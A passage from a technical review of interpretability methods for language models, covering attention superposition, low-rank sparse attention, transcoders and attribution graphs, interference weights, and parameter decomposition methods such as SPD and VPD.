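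Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. It is better evidence that computations are distributed across heads, since the experiment shows that features benefit from several heads but does not show that computations outnumber heads. Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

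Some computations may also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of two layers that contain clear induction heads. A single autoencoder for both layers needed roughly half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error.

### Learning what makes heads attend

Explaining attention requires pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. In 2024, researchers trained two sparse dictionaries on the residual stream entering layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features for queries and 2,400 for keys. They trained the dictionaries mainly to reproduce the attention patterns, because much of the variation in queries and keys affects only scores so low that softmax reduces them to almost nothing. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of a query feature and a key feature, the reconstructed score for head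 $h$ is

$$s^h_{qk} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(x_q)\, M_{ijh}\, c_{ijh}\, b_j(x_k).$$

$M$ is the product of the two dictionaries' output weights. The researchers then trained a mask, $c$, to remove as many pairs as possible without changing the attention patterns. In each layer, it removed more than 99.9% of about 69 million pairs, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000.

Running the model with the reconstructed patterns recovered almost all of the performance it loses when its patterns are removed, although that loss is fairly small. Between 80% and 95% of the features never activated, and many of the rest were hard to interpret.

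In the two-name circuit, name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7 had the same most active pair, a query feature that calls for a name and a key feature for names. Other query features also drew head 10.0's attention to names, some more strongly than others. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why the model has so many name movers, since each might specialise in some of the contexts where a name should come next.

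Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter version of the idea, in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature, and it worked less well. They struggled to bring the error in the attention pattern down to about 25% without using too many features at once. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. They suspect that an attention pattern can't be built from a reasonable number of pairs of one-dimensional features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for small subspaces of several dimensions in which queries and keys align, and reports interpretable ones in large language models.

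### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace both halves of the layer at once. Their method, Lorsa, trains a much wider attention layer to predict the original layer's output from the same input. Each unit reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$:

$$z_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\,(w_v^\top x_k), \qquad \text{output}_q = z_q\, w_o.$$

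Only the units with the largest $z_q$ stay active at each position. For Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, He and colleagues trained about 6,000 units per layer and kept 64 active. Each group of 64 units shares a QK circuit, so there are 96 QK circuits per layer. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

Lorsa recovered induction, copy suppression and other known behaviours, often in narrower forms such as induction for last names only. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, it split arithmetic into simple conditions. Given "36+62=", one unit responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when that number ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In automated tests of how well a language model could explain the units, Lorsa beat sparse autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons, lost 3 and tied the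 rest.

In one test, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Sparse autoencoders generally left less, but their task is easier because they receive the output they have to reconstruct. Most Lorsa units were inactive.

To see whether the units matched original heads, He and colleagues counted the heads needed to account for 90% of each unit's output in Pythia-160M. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more, although elsewhere the paper reports that only about 25% of units are spread over several heads. One unit that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both act as induction heads on their own. Its job is distributed across the two heads, but this is not necessarily superposition.

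Restricting each unit to one output direction can also split a single computation across many units. Luger and colleagues argue that this happens to copying in Lorsa, sparse autoencoders and multitoken transcoders, because copying needs many directions, and that the resulting units might make more sense as one. Lorsa's separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian are consistent with this argument.

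### The case for keeping heads as units

Each head has its own softmax, which is one reason to keep heads as units. A head's OV circuit is linear, so researchers can split it or combine it with others without changing the result. The same is not true of attention scores, because positions compete for attention within a head but not between heads. Suppose one computation requires attending to "Mary" and another to the last newline. Two heads could each give their target nearly all their attention. A single head that scored both targets equally would give each only half, and would write both results at half strength.

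A head can therefore combine jobs with little loss only if they rarely arise at the same position. The three jobs of the early head in Haiku 3.5 meet this condition, since they start from the ends of years, the ends of words and newlines. Competition can also be part of the computation. In the two-head toy model, for example, one head attends to token 0 if it is present and otherwise to the current token. Luger and colleagues don't know how often real heads use competition this way, because they have studied one pair of positions at a time, which would miss it.

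The Lorsa experiments give the argument some support. The error rose sharply when He and colleagues used fewer QK circuits than the layer had heads, or gave each circuit fewer dimensions than an original head. Keeping the original QK weights fixed raised the unexplained variance only from 11.3% to 12.4%. He and colleagues emphasise that the new QK circuits learned something the original ones lack, but the small difference suggests that the original heads already divide attention fairly well.

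The evidence for treating a head's output as a unit is much weaker. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, where theory specifies the correct computation for each factor. Some heads specialised in one factor, some shared a factor with other heads, and some contributed to several. The task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs, so a single head can look uninterpretable even when the heads together carry out a precise computation. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces of attention weights in a small language model typically span several heads.

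The evidence so far supports using heads to study how positions compete for attention, but it doesn't support assuming that each head does exactly one job. Luger and colleagues suggest testing the early head in Haiku 3.5 directly by finding weights for three new heads that each do one of the original head's jobs, then checking whether together they reproduce its output.

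## Explaining weights as connections between learned features

Multiplying weight matrices works for interpreting an attention head because everything apart from its attention pattern is linear. An MLP layer is harder to interpret because its input passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons, many of which each respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore learn a set of features from the activations first, then measure how strongly the weights connect one feature to another.

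Sparse autoencoders can find features before and after an MLP layer, but they don't give a general rule linking them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that, on one input, helps activate a feature after the layer. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature always has this effect, because both depend on all the neurons in between.

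### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active replacement trained to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat y = W_{dec}\, a + b_{dec}.$$

Feature $i$ has an input direction $e_i$, which is a row of $W_{enc}$, and an output direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{dec}$. Its activation $a_i$ depends on how far $x$ points along $e_i$, and it adds $a_i d_i$ to the output. Training minimises

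$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i,$$

where the second term keeps most features inactive on any one input. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is then

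$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Models often strengthen the same information over several layers. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders reduced to features in the first layer. In the researchers' comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

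### Virtual weights and influence on one prompt

With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the connection between two features follows from how the residual stream works. An earlier feature $i$ adds $a_i d_i$ to the stream, and a later feature $j$ reads the stream along $e_j$. Setting layer normalisation aside, the input to feature $j$ therefore includes

$$a_i\,(e_j^\top d_i) = a_i V_{ij}.$$

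The product $V_{ij} = e_j^\top d_i$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$. It is the same on every input, while the activation $a_i$ changes. If $d_i = (1, 2)$ and $e_j = (0.5, 1)$, the virtual weight is 2.5. Feature $i$ then contributes 5 to feature $j$ on a prompt where its activation is 2, and nothing on a prompt where it is inactive. Even a large virtual weight therefore has no influence on a prompt where feature $i$ is inactive. For a cross-layer transcoder, $d_i$ is the sum of the vectors feature $i$ writes before feature $j$'s layer.

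This direct connection stays within one token position. A head can also carry the signal from position $k$ to position $q$, in which case the contribution is

$$a_i\, A_{qk}\,(e_j^\top W_{OV}\, d_i).$$

The part in brackets is again fixed, but the attention weight $A_{qk}$ depends on the prompt.

The same multiplication connects features to the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a feature's input direction by the embedding matrix to see which tokens would activate it most directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones. They reached this interpretation without looking at any text that activated the feature.

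### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how strongly parts of the model influenced one another on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs. They then replace the MLP layers with transcoder features, keeping the recorded patterns and divisors fixed. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

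The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from an active feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has the strength

$$a_s \sum_p e_t^\top M_p\, d_s,$$

where $p$ runs over the routes from $s$ to $t$ that do not pass through another feature. $M_p$ is the identity for the direct route and a product of factors $A_{qk} W_{OV}$ for a route through heads. The direct route contributes the activation times the virtual weight, so an edge combines the virtual weight with everything that heads carry between the two features.

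Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed because softmax is nonlinear. If the patterns could change, the effect of one feature on another would depend on which other features were active, and there would be no unique way to split a feature's input into contributions from other features. With the patterns fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its input before its threshold is applied.

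Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

### How Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Their graph has the following steps:

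1. Features on the two numbers represent each number's last digit, its exact value and its approximate size.
2. At the equals sign, some features respond to combinations of these properties. One responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, while others respond to the approximate sizes of both numbers.
3. The last-digit combination activates features for sums ending in 5. The size combinations activate features for sums near 92.
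4. Together these activate features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of 95.

The features in step 2 work like entries in a lookup table. The graph needs them because a transcoder feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers. If a feature for "the sum is 5" were active on 1+4 and 2+3, its inputs on those two problems would add up to the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4, since both pairs contain the same four contributions. It would therefore have to be active on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which equals 5. An intermediate step that recognises particular combinations of numbers avoids this.

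To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its original activation. Doing this to the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit path but mostly preserved the estimate of the sum's size. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Doing the same to "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 this interpretation predicts. The experiment supports the division into two paths, but the graph did not predict the exact wrong answers.

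The researchers examined virtual weights across all 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only features that were active on at least ten problems, and most connections between these made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can test every possible input. Even so, the team mislabelled several features when it looked only at ordinary text, mistaking, for instance, a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

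### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

Attribution graphs that treat attention patterns as fixed leave some behaviours almost entirely unexplained. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that token.

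Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with QK attributions. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which express the stream at each position as a sum of feature directions $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, plus a constant and an error. Substituting these sums into the attention score gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i(x_q)\, a_j(x_k)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with the constants and errors}.$$

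Each term pairs one query feature with one key feature, as in the dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small, but here the fixed number $v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j$ is computed using the head's own weights.

The researchers also need to know which heads carried a connection in the graph. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore place autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. But one feature's influence on another through an MLP layer is then no longer linear, and may hold only near the prompt they studied.

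In the Sally example, some heads at the first "Sally" attend to "Aunt" because query features for first names match key features for titles before names. These heads help mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

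This effect required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed reduced the number needed by more than half, which suggests that those heads otherwise compensate for the change, as they do in the two-name circuit.

QK attributions also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. Some heads attend from a colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they clash. The model seemed to use these heads to answer whether a banana is yellow, rather than recalling the right colour and comparing it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct from incorrect sums in "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?".

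The method explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern, so researchers still have to look by hand for the positions that compete for a head's attention. Position can also matter, for instance when several names follow a title, but Kamath and colleagues left its role for later work.

### Connections that no computation uses

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time. Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, so they seem better suited to a general explanation, but many of them are by-products of superposition.

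Suppose a stream of two dimensions carries a feature for French text, written along $(1, 0)$, and one for Python code, written along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Two later features read along the same directions, and help the model continue in French and in Python. The virtual weights are:

| From | To "continue in French" | To "continue in Python" |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0.6 |
| Python code | 0.6 | 1 |

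The two weights of 0.6 exist only because the directions overlap. Researchers call these interference weights. If the later features need an input above 0.7 to become active, French text at strength 1 has no effect on "continue in Python". At strength 2, it would supply 1.2 and activate the wrong feature. Discarding small weights would not solve the problem, since a useful connection elsewhere in the model might have a weight of only 0.3.

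Ameisen and colleagues saw this pattern in an 18-layer model. Many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. They got more sensible connections by weighting each virtual weight by how often and how strongly the two features were active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

In the example above, this removes the false connections if French text and the Python continuation never occur together. But it also removes a real inhibitory connection in which feature $i$ reliably keeps feature $j$ inactive, because the product $a_i a_j$ is then always zero.

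Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem where they knew which connections should exist. Their model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

An ideal model would connect each feature only to itself, giving 100 useful connections. The matrix $W^\top W$ has 10,000 entries, so the other 9,900 may be interference. In a second model trained from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first model.

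The researchers consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the model's weights and the ideal ones. The second counts an individual weight as interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or improves it. Testing every weight this way takes too much computation in a large model, so they also tried simpler scores based on how often and how strongly a connection is used. The results were promising, judged by how much useful effect on the loss they retained, but the researchers describe the work as preliminary. In a more complex toy model, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, as they appear to in real models.

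### Separating helpful weights from noise in a one-layer transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, four heads and 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP layer and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This expanded the model to about 331 million weights.

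They measure two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(c)\big].$$

Here $c$ lists what the weight contributes to each logit, and the variance is weighted by the model's output probabilities $p$. The formula approximates the KL divergence caused by removing the weight. A large weight towards an implausible token scores low because the token's probability is small. For example, if a weight adds 1 to the logit of a single token, its effectiveness on that input is 0.125 when the token has a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.0005 when the probability is 0.001.

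In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and moves "E" into second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

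Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest weights connect to Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which makes sense. The largest weights were more misleading for a feature that responds to newlines in blocks of code. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, but position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled. The most effective weights were mostly negative ones from whitespace tokens, which keep the feature inactive on those tokens.

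In a sample of 1,111 weights, almost all of the most effective ones were helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness, so effectiveness alone could not separate them there.

| Virtual weights kept, by effectiveness | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
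| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Much of the expanded model is therefore unnecessary, but keeping even 15% of it leaves about 50 million weights. Keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, badly damages performance. A larger random sample suggested that nearly half of all virtual weights are helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as in the original model. The estimate also ignores any further effect of removing many weights at once. They conclude that finding a better set of features is more likely to yield a sparse explanation than ranking these weights better.

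### How far this explains the original weights

An explanation built from features uses some of the model's own weights directly. For instance, the connection from "IN" to "utions" is a product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, without a transcoder. But the input and output directions of transcoder features come from separate training, so the parts of an explanation that depend on them describe a replacement for the MLP layer.

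Bushnaq and colleagues object that this replacement has a different functional form from the original network. An engineer who knows that one transcoder feature activates another still does not know which numbers in $W_{in}$ or $W_{out}$ to change. That knowledge also gives less assurance about how the model will behave on a different kind of text, where the replacement and the original may diverge.

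*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how such a divergence can arise. The original network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Olah trained a transcoder on data in which one input, with its first three coordinates equal to 1 and the rest 0, made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole input, although the original network does not treat it specially. One active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three, so training favored the wrong mechanism.

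Olah replies that a transcoder has limited room to diverge, because it must match the model's activations after every layer. Two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. He also tried training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. This largely removed the false feature in the toy problem but left some others slightly distorted.

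The argument from matching every layer is weaker for cross-layer transcoders because one feature can write to many later layers and bypass the steps between them. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, but the cross-layer graph hides this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if these features also reinforce one another in the original model, the shorter cross-layer graph is unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known algorithm, in which the transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits.

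The error terms also leave part of the model's computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%. Even then, when transcoder outputs replaced those of every MLP layer, the 18-layer model's top prediction stayed the same on only half the test prompts, which the researchers had chosen to exclude easy predictions.

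Adding error terms makes the replacement match the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the prompt that supplied those terms. The graph doesn't explain the error terms, so tracing stops when it reaches one. On one garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

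A common measure of this gap is the replacement score, the share of influence from the input to the output that never passes through an error term. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a score of 0.617 for the best of four transcoder designs, so more than a third of the influence passes through at least one error term.

Ameisen and colleagues defend attribution graphs as sources of hypotheses that researchers can test on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in their graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This is good support for using the graphs to decide what to test, but weaker support for the whole replacement model as an explanation, because the effects of a change in the replacement and in the original became much less similar over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues say their ultimate goal is to find units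 and connections that are valid on every input, and that attribution graphs fall short of it.

Larger transcoders reduce the reconstruction error, but can split one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Individual features tended to be active on fewer of the prompts as the transcoder grew. Splitting also makes the weights harder to read, since doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of possible connections.

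The researchers deal with this by grouping features into supernodes, though they concede that grouping by hand is laborious and probably loses information. They suggest learning features at several levels of generality instead. Olah considers needless complexity less serious than a wrong mechanism, because researchers can still learn true things about the model from a complicated but faithful account. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting when they divide the parameters themselves, but Turner and colleagues expect similar interference with that approach, because parameter components also pass information through the crowded residual stream.

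## Splitting a model's parameters into components

A transcoder explains an MLP layer by way of a separately trained replacement. Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and writes its weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. If $\theta$ is a list of all the model's weights, then

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_n.$$

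Each $\theta_i$ is a parameter component, a list as long as $\theta$ in which many entries may be zero. The nonzero entries can lie in several heads or layers, so one component can cover a computation that no single head contains. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues use the example of the stored fact that the sky is blue (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025). If one component holds this fact, changing the weights in that component's direction should alter the output whenever the model uses the fact, and deleting the component should not affect the output on other text.

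A tiny network shows what such a split looks like. It stores three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another, and reads them back by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$. Its matrix is the sum of three parts, one for each column:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.87 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}.$$

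If the input contains only the first feature, at strength 1, then $W^\top W x$ is $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, and the ReLU turns both negative values into zero. Deleting the second part, the third or both, or shrinking them by any amount, leaves the output at $(1, 0, 0)$, so the network needs only the first part on this input. Singular value decomposition could not find these three parts, because a matrix of rank two has at most two singular components.

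### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. APD starts with a chosen number of components, each with as many parameters as the whole model, and repeats two steps. First, it runs the original model and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. Then it adds up the $k$ components with the highest estimates, where the user sets $k$, runs the model with that sum as its weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original. Other losses push the sum of all the components towards the original weights and keep the rank of the selected components low.

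Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks like the one above, where a correct decomposition has one component per column of $W$. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a column and its best match averaged 0.996, so the directions were almost exactly right. But the matching columns averaged only 93.5% of the correct length. They suspect the rank penalty caused this, because it shrinks singular values.

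APD also needs a lot of memory, since it would have to store 280 billion numbers for 28 million weights and 10,000 components. Its results depend heavily on $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model, and gradients can misjudge what a component contributes. A commenter on Apollo Research's announcement of its method APD gave the example of a saturated softmax. Suppose a head gives one of two positions nearly all its attention. A small change in that position's score barely affects its share of the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. Yet deleting the weights that produce both scores would reduce that share to 50%. Another commenter had found gradient estimates almost identical to measured effects. Apollo Research had also seen little difference on a small hand-coded model, but expected gradients to be inadequate for larger ones.

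*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced most of this design. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) works with subcomponents, each of which is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A trained function predicts each subcomponent's causal importance, a value from 0 to 1 for how much the model needs it on a given input, so SPD uses neither $k$ nor gradient estimates of importance. Training tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the subcomponents predicted to be unneeded. SPD also drops the penalty on singular values, and the shrinkage disappeared. On the 40-feature network, the average cosine similarity was 1.000 and the average length was 101% of the correct length.

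SPD also gave a different answer from APD on a network with 50 neurons that approximates 100 functions, $y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. SPD split the input matrix of the MLP layer into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each of which uses several neurons. It split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that the network appears to need together on every input, so they form one component of rank 50. APD had split the output matrix into roughly one component per function, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of $k$. They were unsure beforehand how this matrix should be split, and they favor SPD's answer because SPD matched the network's computations more closely, so this result is less certain than the one for the columns of $W$.

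In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, by then a larger group, published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The changes from one method to the next were:

| Fault | Repair | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Every component is as large as the model | Rank-one pieces of single matrices | SPD |
| The user has to guess how many components an input needs | A trained function predicts which ones it needs | SPD |
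| Gradients can misjudge importance | Training removes parts and measures the effect | SPD |
| Random removals miss the most damaging combinations | An adversary searches for them | VPD |
| A rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs | A penalty on frequent use | VPD |
| The importance function sees only one subcomponent's own activation | One network reads activations from the whole model | VPD |

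### VPD step by step

For each weight matrix $W^l$, VPD learns a set of subcomponents and calculates what they leave out:

$$W^l = \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top + \Delta^l.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $V_c^l$ and writes along $U_c^l$. The number of subcomponents, $C$, can exceed the rank of the matrix, as in the three-part example. The remainder $\Delta^l$ makes the sum exact throughout training. It can have any rank, so it could contain computations that the subcomponents should explain. VPD prevents this by fixing the remainder's causal importance at zero, so the model has to work with any fraction of the remainder removed.

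One training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on a batch of text. Record the vector that enters each weight matrix, and the output probabilities.
2. Feed the recorded vectors to the causal importance network, which gives each subcomponent a value $g$ at each token position.
3. Choose a number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each position, and compute the mask $m = g + (1 - g)\,r$.
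4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add up the results to get new matrices, and run the model with these. The remainder gets a mask in the same way.
5. Measure the KL divergence from the original output, add the penalties, and update the subcomponents and the causal importance network together.

If $g$ is 1, the mask is 1 whatever $r$ is, so the subcomponent is always fully present. If $g$ is 0, the mask equals $r$, so the subcomponent can be anywhere from fully absent to fully present. If $g$ is 0.6, the mask can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, which amounts to a prediction that removing up to 40% of the subcomponent leaves the output unchanged. Masks differ between tokens, so the model runs with different weights at "Mary" than at "to".

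In SPD, a very small network predicts each subcomponent's importance from one number, which measures how much of the input lies along $V_c$. But whether the model needs a subcomponent can also depend on what later layers do with its output. VPD therefore uses a single transformer that reads the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, at every position in the text. For the four-layer language model, this additional transformer has eight layers and a width of 2,048. These dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as in the matrices it helps decompose.

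VPD chooses $r$ in two ways. The first samples each value uniformly from 0 to 1. The second uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts $r$ within the same range by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. The adversary makes three adjustments per training step and carries its values over to the next batch, because a thorough new search each time would take too much computation. In both cases VPD masks only a random subset of the matrices, which exposes the decomposition to a wider variety of removals.

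The full loss has five terms:

| Term | What it measures | Purpose | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence with random $r$ | Keep the output right under typical removals, and stop training from stalling early | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence with the adversary's $r$ | Keep the output right under the worst removals it finds | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Total causal importance | Make the model need few subcomponents at each position | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
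| Frequency minimality | Causal importance, weighted by how often the subcomponent is needed | Separate unrelated jobs | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Remainder size | Average squared entry of $\Delta$ | Make the subcomponents add up to the weights without the remainder | $10^7$ |

If a batch has $N$ token positions and $s_c = \sum_n g_{n,c}^{\,p}$ is the total use of subcomponent $c$, the two minimality losses are

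$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

The power $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to $s_c$ at the start but about 0.4 at the end, so the penalty on small values grows and training pushes them to zero.

The frequency term is needed because two unrelated pieces can add up to a single rank-one matrix. If both write along $u$, then $u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u (v_1 + v_2)^\top$. Suppose each piece matters at four positions, and never both at the same one. The total importance is 8 whether the pieces are merged into one subcomponent or kept as two. The frequency term, before dividing by $N$, is $8 \log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ for the merged version and $2 \times 4 \log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ for the separate one, so the penalty is lower when the pieces are separate. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of such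 merging in some decompositions, where a subcomponent would do one job when the input pointed along $V_c$ and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way.

### Why the model must tolerate any combination of removals

Suppose that on some input one part adds +1 to a logit and another adds −1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would pass as unneeded in a test that only removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together. But removing just the first lowers the logit by 1, and applying masks of 0.2 and 0.9 to the two parts, respectively, makes their combined contribution $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$ instead of 0. VPD therefore has to count both parts as causally important on this input.

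The same example shows why random masks are a weak test. Independent random masks on the two parts typically shift the logit by about 0.4, while an adversary can shift it by 1. With 100 such pairs affecting the same logit, random masks typically shift it by about 4, because most of the errors cancel. An adversary that keeps every positive part and removes every negative one shifts it by 100. Bushnaq and colleagues found this kind of gap in practice when they trained without an adversary. (An unlimited adversary can also exploit harmless interference, so withstanding every possible attack is not the goal.)

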